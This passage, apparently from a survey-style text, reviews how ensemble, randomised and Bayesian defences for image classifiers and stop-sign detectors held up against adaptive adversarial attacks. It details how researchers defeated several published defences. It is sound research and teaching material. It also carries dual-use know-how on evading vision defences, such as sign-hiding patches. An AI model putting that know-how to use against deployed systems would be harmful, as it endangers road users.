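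Warren He and colleagues also broke two defences whose designers had chosen parts that complement each other. One was *feature squeezing*, which classifies an image as it is, with fewer colours, and after smoothing, and raises an alarm if the results differ too much. In its original tests, it had told clean images from altered ones with 99.74% accuracy, but the adaptive attack succeeded on every image. Beating the full defence took a 23% larger alteration than beating colour reduction alone on handwritten digits, but a smaller one on CIFAR-10.

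The other defence combined one general classifier of digits with 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits. Its designers expected that no attack could fool the general classifier and all the relevant specialists at once. He et al. minimised the sum of all these classifiers' errors, which produced a unanimous wrong answer for every image. The ensemble made the attack harder, since the alterations had to be 81% larger than for a single classifier, but they were still small.

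### Stronger attacks on diverse ensembles

Tramèr and colleagues could at first question the ADP results without a new kind of attack. They noticed that Pang and colleagues had run PGD for only ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation limit, which leaves an attack little room to change direction. Another warning sign was that the ADP ensemble had scored 30.4% at a limit of 0.02, above the 27.8% of an adversarially trained model, which seemed unlikely.

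The released networks had a reported robust accuracy of 48.4% at a perturbation limit of 0.01, but strengthening the attack in stages reduced this sharply. Tripling the step size lowered robust accuracy to 26%. It then fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per image. For the remaining images, a different attack started from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassified and moved it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. Repeating this a few times brought robust accuracy to 0%.

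Tramèr and colleagues also broke an ensemble based on *error-correcting codes*, which gives each label a string of zeros and ones, trains each network to predict one digit, and picks the label whose string is closest to the networks' outputs. The ensemble had appeared to keep nearly 40% accuracy at a limit of 0.5. But that limit lets an attacker turn every image the same grey, so a ten-class classifier cannot be right 40% of the time. A series of logarithms had made the gradient numerically unstable, which inflated the measured accuracy. Once the attack bypassed the logarithms and tried each wrong label in turn, robust accuracy at a limit of 0.031 fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) later reported better results with a changed design and adversarial training, but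 noted that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

A third ensemble, EMPIR, took a majority vote of three networks that store their numbers with different precision. An attack that targeted the average of their probabilities, without modelling the vote, still reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 1.5%.

The experiments in *TRS* put all four training methods through the same white-box attack, PGD with 50 steps, on CIFAR-10:

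| Training method | What it separates | Robust accuracy, limit 0.01 | Robust accuracy, limit 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Probabilities of wrong labels | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | Directions of gradients | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| TRS without smoothing | Directions of gradients | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE | Non-robust features | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS | Directions of gradients, with smoothing | 50.5% | 15.1% |

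Separating the gradients did not help without smoothing. DVERGE did much better than ADP and GAL, but an ensemble whose members shared only 3% to 6% of their adversarial examples still misclassified about 90% of images at a perturbation limit of 0.02. Yang and colleagues expected this weakness, since their method spreads vulnerabilities among the members rather than removing them. All of these limits are below the standard 0.031.

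### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built an ensemble inside a single network, which seemed to achieve high robustness without adversarial training. They reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 at the standard limit, close to the best known for any method, and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes.

The defence first makes several copies of the image at different resolutions. It shrinks each copy, adds random noise, enlarges it to the original size and adds noise again. It also randomly shifts the copies and changes their colour and contrast. The network receives all the copies stacked together. A person can recognise an object in both a sharp and a blurred picture. To fool the network, an attacker now has to find a change that works at every resolution.

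Small additional classifiers predict the label from several layers of the network, not only the last. These classifiers form the ensemble, but they are far from independent because each layer works on the output of the layers before it.

A rule called *CrossMax* combines the scores. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that no layer can dominate just by producing large numbers. Next, it subtracts each label's highest adjusted score from all of that label's scores. Finally, it takes each label's third-highest score and picks the label for which it is largest. In the example below, an attacker has fooled layer 3. The example has only three layers, so it uses the second-highest score.

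| | Stop | Yield | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Layer 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Average | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Averaging gives "speed limit", but CrossMax gives "stop".

The same property makes the rule hard to attack with gradients. In the example, CrossMax's result for "speed limit" comes from layer 2. Raising layer 1's score for "speed limit" from 1 to 2 doesn't change the result, so an attacker following the gradient won't work on layer 1, even though fooling it would help. The random noise also makes attacks harder. Each run of the network uses new noise, so the gradient points in a different direction every time, and an attack that follows these gradients makes little progress.

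Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, confirmed the masking with a control test. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack code on the retrained network. The attack found one for only 60% of the images, so its failures on the real defence were not evidence of robustness.

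They then trained the defence with the published code and attacked it in stages. Two changes did most of the work. They developed the alterations on a copy of the network that averaged the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax, and then tried them on the real defence. They also averaged over the defence's randomness, a technique called *expectation over transformation*:

gradient ≈ (1/n) × [ gradient with noise r_1 + … + gradient with noise r_n ]

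Averaging over noise samples, like averaging over photographs in the sticker attack, removes most of the random variation. About 100 samples per step were enough.

| Attack at the standard limit | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Alterations developed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
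| Averaging over the randomness as well | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different error measure | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These figures come from 100 test images per dataset, so they are uncertain by a few percentage points, but the fall is far larger than that.

In the first version of this evaluation, each stage of the attack measured the limit of 8/255 from the image that the previous stage had produced, not from the original, so the permitted changes added up. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the total change could reach 160/255, 20 times the limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error and published the corrected results above. Their new attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the originals.

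Fort maintained that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" under attacks that respect the limit. The corrected figures of 11% and 14% are above zero but far below the original claims. The test did not include the strongest versions in the 2024 paper, which used larger models and adversarial training, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them.

The original case for the defence rested partly on the pictures that attacks on it produce. An attack that starts from a plain grey image turns it into a picture that people can recognise as the target label, as also happens with many robust networks. But Zhang and colleagues cite this defence and an earlier one, ME-Net, as evidence that a network can have this property and still be easy to fool.

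### What does an ensemble add to adversarial training?

Diversity terms have not replaced adversarial training, so recent work combines the two. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, describe a method called collaborative ensemble adversarial training, or CEAT. It trains three ResNet-20 networks on attacks against the whole ensemble, and gives more weight to images on which two of the networks disagree, because the third network's answer can decide those cases. Network a minimises

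J(f_a(x'), y) + λ·u·|f_a(x) − y|² + μ·w·|f_a(x') − f_a(x)|²

where x' is the altered version of x, and y in the squared term is the ideal output, with 100% on the correct label. The last term asks the network to give the same output before and after the attack. Its weight w is exp(μ·|h_b − h_c|), where h_b and h_c are the probabilities that the other two networks give the correct label on the altered image. If they agree, w is 1. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, w is about 55 at μ = 5. The weight u does the same for unaltered images, with λ in place of μ.

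Li and colleagues compared CEAT with earlier methods on CIFAR-10 at the standard limit, combining those methods with adversarial training too. The row for plain ensemble training comes from their test of CEAT without its added terms.

| Three ResNet-20 networks | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 79.6% | 42.6% | 34.7% |
| ADP | 84.2% | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| TRS | 80.4% | 45.7% | 39.1% |
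| DVERGE | 85.4% | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| Plain ensemble adversarial training | 85.5% | 56.4% | not reported |
| CEAT | 85.7% | 59.3% | 51.8% |

CEAT also beat FASTEN, the best of the earlier methods in this comparison, which reached 51.4% under PGD and 47.7% under AutoAttack. But plain ensemble training, with no diversity or collaboration term, also beat every earlier method under PGD, and it accounts for about five points of CEAT's eight-point lead over FASTEN. The added terms contribute the other three points, less than one of which comes from weighting by disagreement. Most of the gain seems to come from the training procedure, including attacks on the whole ensemble and a separate optimiser for each network.

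Yang and colleagues had found a similar pattern with ensembles of five networks. Adding DVERGE to adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images and robustness to transfer attacks. Against larger white-box attacks, though, the ensemble did worse than one that used adversarial training alone. Small networks have limited capacity, so learning diverse non-robust features leaves less of it for robust ones.

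These comparisons are all between ensembles. Measuring what the ensemble contributes would require a comparison with a single adversarially trained network that uses the same total computation, for example one that needs three times the computation of a ResNet-20. The attacks would also have to be equally thorough. Twenty steps of PGD take 60 gradient calculations against three networks and only 20 against one, so allowing both attacks the same number of calculations would give the attack on the ensemble fewer steps and make the ensemble look better than it is. Running each attack until more steps stop helping is fairer. Li and colleagues did not include a single network in their comparison, so their results do not show whether three small networks are better than one larger one.

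In 2018, Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for a single adversarially trained network, about five points below CEAT's result, although the networks and attacks differ. By 2024, the best models had reached roughly 70% at the same limit, judging by Zhang and colleagues' remark that the 72% first claimed for "Ensemble everything everywhere" was close to or above the record. These leading models show that scale and better training have added far more robustness than any diversity term, but they do not settle the question at equal computation because they were single networks much larger than three ResNet-20s.

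Adding members to an ensemble has so far improved robustness only a little. Li and colleagues trained four ResNet-20 networks instead of three, which took about a third more computation. Robust accuracy rose from 51.8% to about 53% under AutoAttack and did not rise under PGD.

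## Does choosing the models at random help?

In most of the ensembles described so far, every member processes every image, so an attacker who has copies of the members can check in advance whether a sticker will work. A *randomised ensemble* instead draws one member at random for each image and uses that member's label. The attacker may know all the members and the probability of each draw, but not which member will classify the sign. The method also takes less computation, because only one network runs for each image.

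### A game between defender and attacker

Suppose again that network A misreads a sign when someone darkens its upper half, and network B when someone darkens its lower half, but the attacker has only enough tinted film for one half. If the car always uses A, film on the upper half always fools it. If the car picks A or B with equal probability for each image, film on either half fools it on average in only 50% of images. If the attacker has enough film for both halves, both networks misread the sign, so choosing at random doesn't help.

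This is a *zero-sum game*, because the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. It is in a *Nash equilibrium* when neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the attacker has enough film to cover one half, no fixed choice is stable. When the defender settles on A, the attacker darkens the upper half, so the defender switches to B and the attacker moves the film to the lower half. This cycle stops only when the defender chooses the model by coin toss and the attacker chooses the half the same way.

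Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that a mixture of two classifiers can beat any single classifier, under certain conditions. They consider two classes of image and an attacker who pays a price λ, between 0 and 1, for each altered image. The price represents limited computing power or the risk of detection. The attacker tries to maximise

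share of images misclassified − λ × share of images altered

The defender starts with any classifier h_1, finds the best attack on it, and adds a classifier h_2 that performs as well as possible against that attack. For each image, the defender uses h_1 with probability a and h_2 otherwise. If a is below 1 but larger than both λ and 1 − λ, the attacker's best score is lower against this mixture than against h_1 alone.

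Suppose the penalty λ for altering an image is 0.3 and the probability a of choosing h_1 is 0.8. An alteration that fools only h_1 gains the attacker 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 per image when h_1 is used alone, and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 when the classifier is chosen at random. An alteration that fools only h_2 works 20% of the time and gains 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so it isn't worth making. The proof depends on the penalty. As λ approaches zero, a has to approach 1, so h_2 is almost never chosen. An attacker who puts stickers on a stop sign does the work once and affects every frame that every passing car records, so the penalty per image is close to zero.

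Pinot and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not randomise. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) dropped both this assumption and the penalty on the attacker, and proved that the game always has strategies arbitrarily close to an equilibrium. Without the penalty, the best randomised classifier is never worse than the best fixed one, but it may be no better. In one of their examples, two simple classifiers are each wrong on every attacked input, and choosing between them by coin toss lowers the error rate to 75%.

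Pinot and colleagues tested their idea on CIFAR-10 at the standard limit, using an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and, for the other 20%, a network trained in the ordinary way on adversarial examples made for the first. They reported a robust accuracy of 55%, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Two groups independently broke this defence in 2022, and the 55% figure was too high. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) report in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that an attack can fool the ordinary network on every image. An attacker can therefore target the adversarially trained network on the 58% of images where it is vulnerable, and the ordinary network on the rest. The expected error is at least 0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2, or 55%, so robust accuracy could not exceed 45%.

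### How far can a random draw reduce the error?

Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out the limits of randomised ensembles without putting a price on attacks. They define a classifier's risk as its error rate when the attacker picks the most damaging permitted alteration for each image. If the members' own risks, in increasing order, are r_1 to r_M, then

smallest of r_1/1, r_2/2, …, r_M/M ≤ risk of the randomised ensemble ≤ r_M

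For three networks with risks of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the three quotients are 0.4, 0.25 and 0.2, so the risk cannot fall below 0.2. To reach this minimum, the defender must use each network a third of the time. It also requires that no alteration fools two networks at once, and that the networks' vulnerable images overlap so much that only 60% of images are vulnerable on at least one network. An attack on those images then works a third of the time, so the risk is 0.6/3 = 0.2. If a single alteration instead fools every network that is vulnerable on an image, using the three equally often gives a risk of 0.5, which is worse than the 0.4 from using the best network alone.

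If an attacker can fool each member on every image, as with networks that have had only ordinary training, each member's risk is 100% and the floor is 1/M. Ten such networks could in theory bring the risk down to 10%, but only if no single alteration fools more than one of them. If one alteration fools all ten, the risk stays at 100%. When the members are chosen with equal probability, the risk on an image is the largest share of them that a single alteration can fool.

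Drawing one of ten networks at random can work better or worse than a majority vote, depending on how many of them a single alteration can fool. If no alteration can fool more than three, the vote is always right, while the random draw is wrong up to 30% of the time. If one alteration can make six of them give the same wrong label, the vote is wrong every time and the draw is wrong 60% of the time.

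Dbouk and Shanbhag found the exact condition under which choosing at random between two networks helps. Let r_1 and r_2 be the networks' risks, and let D be the share of images on which an attacker can fool either network, but not both with the same alteration. Choosing by coin toss beats always using the better network only if D is greater than the difference between the two risks, and the risk is then (r_1 + r_2 − D)/2. For example, if the networks have risks of 0.4 and 0.5 and D is 0.2, the coin toss has a risk of 0.35. Otherwise, the defender should always use the better network. An uneven split, such as 80 to 20, never beats the better of these two options.

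The upper bound, r_M, guarantees that a randomised ensemble is no worse than its worst member. Averaging the members' scores has no such guarantee. Suppose that on half of the stop signs in a set, model A gives "stop" a margin of +1 and model B gives it −3, and that on the other half the margins are swapped. Each model misreads half of the signs. The average margin is −1 on every sign, so the averaged ensemble misreads all of them, even without an attack. Choosing a model at random gives the wrong answer half the time. Dbouk and Shanbhag constructed an example of this kind, but they do not conclude that averaging is more vulnerable in general.

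A method called BARRE trains randomised ensembles by adding networks one at a time and training each on attacks against the whole ensemble. Five ResNet-20 networks trained this way reached 47.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the standard limit. A single adversarially trained ResNet-20, which needs the same computation per image, reached 42.0%. Most of the gain did not depend on BARRE, since five networks adversarially trained from different starting weights reached 45.8%.

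With four networks, BARRE and a conventional ensemble both scored about 46%, but the ensemble used four times the computation. Dbouk and Shanbhag also found that one larger adversarially trained network can match a conventional ensemble at equal computation. Choosing a network at random therefore uses computation more efficiently than a conventional ensemble does, although the system still has to train and store all the networks.

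The BARRE ensemble's risk was 52.7%, still far above the theoretical minimum of 12.6% for its five members, whose individual risks were between 58% and 63%. Part of the gap comes from ordinary mistakes, because the ensemble misclassified 24% of unaltered images. The rest comes from alterations that each fool several members, even after training designed to prevent this.

### New detectors for every frame

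If a defender picks at random from a small fixed set of models, the attacker has only a few to prepare for. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead creates ten new detectors for every camera frame. It starts from a small version of YOLO and uses a *HyperNetwork*, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Each new set of random numbers, called noise, produces a different detector.

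A standard HyperNetwork for this detector would need 635 million adjustable values. AdROD keeps the original weights W of each layer and generates only a correction:

W' = W + B·A

B has only four columns and A has four rows, so multiplying them produces a large table of weights from relatively few numbers. This reduces the HyperNetwork to about 10 million values. Wu and colleagues trained it on ordinary images only and penalised it for generating detectors with correlated weights.

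Different weights alone gave little protection, so AdROD also scrambles the image differently for each detector. It divides the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and rearranges the pixels within each block, using a separate order for red, green and blue. The same random numbers determine the detector's weights and the rearrangement, so each detector can process its own scrambled version, while an attacker's patch reaches each detector in a different form.

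The system then has to combine ten sets of detections. Keeping every object that any detector finds makes a sign hard to hide, but it also produces many false alarms. Wu and colleagues noticed that the detectors disagree strongly about an attacked sign, because the patch hides it from only some of them, and that the detectors tend to agree more about ordinary false alarms. AdROD accepts all detections with a confidence of at least 0.5, and it uses this difference to filter the weaker ones, accepting only those at the ten positions in the image where the detectors' scores vary most. Finally, it merges the result with the original detector's output on the unscrambled image.

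Wu and colleagues tested each part on 256 photographs of stop signs, to which they digitally added a patch that hides the sign. They made the patch with SysAdv, an attack tailored to the sizes at which signs appear from a moving car. The table gives detection quality as mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises with correct detections and falls with false alarms.

| Version | Attack success rate | Detection quality, ordinary images |
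|---|---|---|
| Undefended YOLO | 72.8% | 0.562 |
| Undefended YOLO on scrambled images | 83.4% | 0.132 |
| Ten generated detectors, no added diversity | 70.5% | 0.562 |
| Diverse weights only | 61.3% | 0.544 |
| Paired scrambling only | 49.8% | 0.476 |
| Diverse weights and paired scrambling | 19.5% | 0.424 |
| The same with the disagreement rule | 19.5% | 0.541 |

Generating ten detectors without making them different hardly helped. Using diverse weights and scrambling together reduced the attack success rate by 51 percentage points, compared with 30 points for the sum of their separate effects. The disagreement rule recovered most of the lost detection quality.

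A model adversarially trained against patches on stop signs did about as well as AdROD on this attack, failing 19.0% of the time. But when Wu and colleagues put rectangular patches on people, it failed 67.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for AdROD, which had not been trained on any attack.

### Road tests and adaptive attacks

In an outdoor test, Wu and colleagues stuck a printed patch on a stop sign and drove a camera towards it on a private road, starting 20 metres away. The patch had no effect on the undefended detector beyond 12 metres, but it hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, in every frame between 8 and 4 metres, and in 46% of frames within 4 metres. With AdROD running continuously, the patch hid the sign in an average of 2.5% of frames over the whole approach. The average was 5.8% with an on-demand version, which starts the ten detectors only after a tracked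 sign suddenly disappears for three frames.

The results were weaker in a third-party vehicle security challenge, where a wide-angle camera made the sign look smaller. Two patches hid the sign from the undefended detector in 75.9% and 71.9% of frames. Continuous AdROD reduced these rates to 31.0% and 21.9%, and the on-demand version reduced them to about 34% for both patches. The percentages match whole numbers of frames out of 29 and 32, which suggests that each run had only about 30 frames.

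To test adaptive attacks, Wu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows everything about the system except the random numbers it will use. This attacker generates sample detectors and optimises a patch against them and the original detector together. The success rate rose from 19.5% to at most 25.7% with two sample detectors, but fell to between 15% and 18% with ten. In another attack, the attacker also tried to evade the disagreement rule by making the sample detectors' scores more alike, but this only weakened the patch.

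The fall in attack success with ten samples is suspicious, because averaging over more of a defence's randomness usually makes an attack stronger. Defeating "Ensemble everything everywhere" took about 100 samples per step. Patches made with ten samples also hid the sign from the undefended detector only 22% to 33% of the time. Wu and colleagues argue that one patch cannot easily hide a sign from so many detectors, but their optimisation may have failed to find a patch that could.

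Randomness can mask gradients, so *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends freezing the random numbers and confirming that the attack succeeds before turning the randomness back on. Every adaptive test on AdROD kept the random numbers secret, and none used more than ten sample detectors. A stronger attack could well exceed 25.7%. Wu and colleagues also did not test ten fixed detectors, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from secrecy and how much from using ten different detectors.

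### Stopping in time

On a small computer designed for vehicles and robots, running AdROD continuously cut the detector's speed from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4. At 5.4 frames per second, a car moving at 40 km/h travels about two metres between frames. The on-demand version runs at nearly full speed until a tracked sign disappears. It then runs the generated detectors one at a time and stops once one of them finds the missing sign, so it averaged 13.9 frames per second under attack.

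Wu and colleagues then simulated a car approaching a stop sign with a patch on it. The car began to brake after detecting the sign in three frames within a short time, at least two of them consecutive. Without a defence, the car missed more stops as its speed rose. With either version of AdROD, it stopped every time at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h it still stopped every time with the continuous version, but occasionally failed to stop with the on-demand version because it passed the sign before the system had tracked the sign and detected that it had disappeared.

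These simulations processed 20 frames per second, which was too fast for continuous AdROD on the small computer. In a further test at lower frame rates, down to five per second, continuous AdROD still missed no stops at 40 km/h. The on-demand version missed more stops.

AdROD defends only against attacks on real objects, so it would not stop an appearing attack and would probably make one easier. If a patch makes only a few of the ten detectors report a sign that doesn't exist, their strong disagreement is a reason for the system to keep the detection. The on-demand version also never activates if the patch hides the sign from the start. The experiments measured hidden stop signs and did not test whether AdROD prevents a stop sign from being read as a speed limit.

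### Many frames of the same sign

A car sees a sign in many frames, and AdROD draws new detectors for each. With a fixed detector, failures tend to come in long runs, as they did between 8 and 4 metres in the outdoor test. New draws can break up these runs. Suppose the car needs to find the sign in at least three of ten frames, and failures in different frames are independent. The undefended detector in the security challenge failed 75.9% of the time, and at that rate the car would find the sign in fewer than three frames in 55% of approaches. With continuous AdROD, the failure rate was 31.0%, which reduces this to 0.2% of approaches. The true figure for AdROD will be higher, because the distance, the light and the patch affect all ten draws.

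However, new draws help the attacker if one wrong reading is enough to cause harm. A sticker that works on 5% of draws has a 79% chance of working at least once in 30 frames with independent draws, whereas a sticker that fails against a fixed model will probably keep failing. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to a persistent attacker and is often unnecessary for robustness. It recommends avoiding randomness where possible.

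A vote over frames corrects isolated errors, but it also removes much of the uncertainty that randomness creates. If a sticker fools 30% of the possible detectors, a vote over many frames will almost always be right, and if it fools 70%, the vote will almost always be wrong. The attacker only needs a sticker that fools most of the detectors, and doesn't have to predict which one will be drawn. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves a related result, that a majority vote over enough draws, chosen once and then kept, is with high probability nearly as robust as the randomised classifier it came from. Over many frames, a randomised ensemble therefore behaves much like a large fixed one, and both are limited by failures shared by their models.

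The random choice can also happen once per car. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *'What's in the box?!'*, propose training three to eight models so that attacks on one rarely transfer to the others, then giving each deployed system one of them at random. Suppose a sticker on a sign fools one of eight models. If each car keeps one model, one car in eight misreads the sign in nearly every frame, so voting over frames cannot correct the error. Voting does correct it if every car draws a new model for each frame, because each car then misreads the sign in only about one frame in eight.

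If cars draw a new model for each frame, every car must carry all the models, or the HyperNetwork that generates them. An attacker who takes one car apart then has everything except the random numbers. With one model per car, the attacker gets only that model, and would have to take apart several cars to attack the different models jointly.

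## Are Bayesian neural networks harder to fool?

A Bayesian neural network is in effect an ensemble, with members drawn from a posterior distribution over the network's weights w. Bayes' rule gives this posterior from the prior p(w) and the labelled training images D:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D)

The term p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the correct labels. Settings that fit the training images well gain probability, and the others lose it. For an image x, the system draws n networks from the posterior and averages their outputs:

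p(label | x, D) ≈ (1/n) × [ p(label | x, w_1) + … + p(label | x, w_n) ]

Probable networks come up more often in the draw, so a plain average already gives them more weight.

Disagreement between the sampled networks might also reveal an attack. Entropy, which is 0 bits if one label has 100% and 1 bit if two labels have 50% each, serves as the measure of uncertainty. For the averaged output it has two parts:

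total uncertainty = average entropy of the individual networks + disagreement between them

If two networks both give "stop" and "speed limit" 50% each, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it comes from ambiguity in the image. If one network gives "stop" 99% and the other gives "speed limit" 99%, the total is still 1 bit, but 0.92 bits come from disagreement between the networks. This disagreement is called *epistemic uncertainty*. It reflects a lack of knowledge, so it should be high for images unlike the training data. A system could reject such images, which might include adversarial examples.

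### Approximating the posterior

Nobody can compute the posterior of a neural network exactly, so researchers approximate it. The main methods differ in accuracy and cost:

- *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) moves through the space of possible weights like a ball rolling over a landscape whose valleys are the well-fitting networks, and records its position at intervals. With enough steps, the recorded networks follow the true posterior. HMC is the standard for accuracy but is too slow for large networks.
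- *Variational inference* chooses a simple family of distributions, for example a separate bell curve for each weight. It then adjusts the centres and widths to bring the result as close as possible to the posterior. This is much faster, but it misses any structure that the family cannot represent.
- *Monte Carlo dropout* randomly switches off some of the network's units each time it processes an image, and treats each pattern of missing units as one draw. It needs only one trained network.

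### An ideal network with no adversarial examples

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, showed that an idealised network meeting two conditions would have no adversarial examples. They count only confident errors, for example those with a probability above 90%, because a system can reject an unsure answer. The first condition is that the network correctly labels every training image with full certainty, along with every variant that should have the same label, such as a shifted copy. The second is that its epistemic uncertainty is high everywhere except close to those images.

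The proof relies on the network's output changing continuously with the pixels. Each training image and each variant therefore has a small ball around it in which the network still gives the right label with high confidence. Outside all the balls, the second condition keeps the confidence below the threshold. The network is therefore either right or unsure on every possible image.

The proof relies mainly on the second condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Gal and Smith note that they did not prove such a network exists. Real networks also fall short of the first condition, because nobody can list every change of light, angle and dirt that leaves a sign's meaning intact. A network that is unsure about the missing variants would reject genuine signs. The proof also assumes that no training image is ambiguous, although Gal and Smith expect that a modified proof could relax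 this assumption.

One test of the idea used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on artificial images of three digits. An attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.1 changed the predicted label of 14% of the images, compared with 10% for random noise of the same size. For an ordinary network, the attack changed 52% of the labels and the noise changed 3%. However, the attack drew only one new network for each gradient calculation, so an attack that averaged over many draws might have changed many more labels.

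Gal and Smith found that a network with dropout had "holes", regions far from the training data where it was still confident. They searched for these holes without using gradients and produced meaningless images that the network labelled with more than 90% confidence in about three quarters of attempts, though they made only 15 images. Combining several dropout networks filled some of the holes. An attack with changes of up to 0.175 still changed the label of 79% of digits for a group of four such networks, compared with 91% for one.

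### Do the gradients cancel?

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) gives a different reason to expect robustness. Every possible image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. Real images fill only a thin surface in this space, because most combinations of pixel values look like noise. A very wide network fully trained on unlimited data makes no errors anywhere on this surface. Moving along the surface therefore doesn't raise the error, so any remaining gradient is perpendicular to it.

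The training data do not determine how a network behaves off the surface. Carbone and colleagues proved that for any network with gradient v at an image, there is another with the same outputs on the surface and gradient −v. Both fit the data equally well, so they have the same posterior probability if the prior favours neither, and their gradients cancel:

average over the posterior of ∇L(x, w) = 0

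Here L is the network's error and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels. An attack that follows the average gradient has no direction to follow. Real networks depart from each of the theorem's assumptions:

| Assumption | Real networks |
|---|---|
| Unlimited training data | The data are finite, with few examples of rare signs |
| Unlimited width and no error anywhere on the surface | Networks have limited width and misread some ordinary images |
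| Networks drawn from the true posterior | HMC comes close, while variational inference and dropout use simpler distributions |
| A prior that favours no setting of the weights | The usual prior is a bell curve, which favours small weights |
| A smooth surface of real images | Nobody knows the shape of this surface for photographs |

Carbone and colleagues expected the effect to survive moderate departures from the limit, but acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to tell how close a real network is to it.

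Even in the limit, the theorem covers only the slope at unaltered images. Suppose that brightening part of a stop sign raises the probability of "speed limit" in half of the sampled networks and the probability of "stop" in the other half. A tiny change has no effect on the average. A larger one could bring the first half to 99% for "speed limit", while the second half cannot go above 100% for "stop", so the average for "stop" would fall to about 50%. If an alteration moves more than half of the networks towards the wrong label, the averaged prediction can be wrong. An attack can search for such alterations by starting from a random point near the image, where the theorem no longer applies.

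Carbone and colleagues tested networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, using PGD and the single-step *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), with changes limited to 0.1. An HMC network kept 97% accuracy on digits under PGD but only 85% under random noise of the same size. Random noise did more harm than either gradient attack in three of the four combinations of dataset and inference method. Carbone and colleagues took this as confirmation that the gradients had vanished. But PGD is supposed to find the worst change within the limit, so if it does less harm than random noise, the attack is failing, which is a strong sign of gradient masking.

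### Errors in the earlier tests

In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues examined the published code behind several claims that Bayesian networks are robust. They accepted Carbone and colleagues' theorem but found three mistakes in the experiments. These mistakes also affected a longer follow-up, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022).

The first mistake was to apply softmax twice. A Bayesian network's averaged output already consists of probabilities, but the attack code converted them again as if they were raw scores. With ten labels, a second softmax turns a probability of 100% into 23%, which weakens the gradient that the attack follows.

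The second was to average the wrong quantity. The network's decision depends on its average probabilities, so the attack should raise the error of that average:

error of the average: −log( (1/n) × [ p_1 + … + p_n ] )

average of the errors: −(1/n) × [ log p_1 + … + log p_n ]

Here p_i is the probability that network i gives to the correct label. The code used the second formula. If one network's p_i has fallen to 0.01%, reducing it further raises the value of the second formula a lot but hardly changes the first, so the attack wastes effort on networks it has already fooled.

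The third was numerical, because the networks produced such large scores before softmax that many gradients came out as exactly zero. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 to develop the attack, then tested the altered images on the original network.

After these corrections, robust accuracy under PGD on digits fell from a reported 97.0% to 2.2% for HMC, and from 93.8% to 0.1% for variational inference. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the mistakes, because the new test seems to have allowed changes of up to 0.3 instead of 0.1. The comparison is fairer on pictures of clothing, where both groups used a limit of 0.1. Carbone and colleagues reported 82.6% for HMC, and Feng and colleagues measured 6.7%, although on a different network.

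Smith and Gal also reported in 2018 that a dropout network's uncertainty could help detect altered photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found that Smith and Gal's code left some layers in training mode, so each result depended on the other images in the batch, and clean and altered images were in separate batches. The code also reduced the brightness range of the noisy comparison images from 0–255 to 0–1, which made them all look nearly alike. After Feng's group corrected these errors, rejecting the most uncertain images worked no better than rejecting images at random.

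A third defence, by Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2021), added a penalty during training. The original tests attacked one randomly drawn network instead of the average. With a perturbation limit of 0.16, robust accuracy under PGD was only 11.4% in the original test and fell to 4.2% in the corrected one.

### Fooling the averaged prediction

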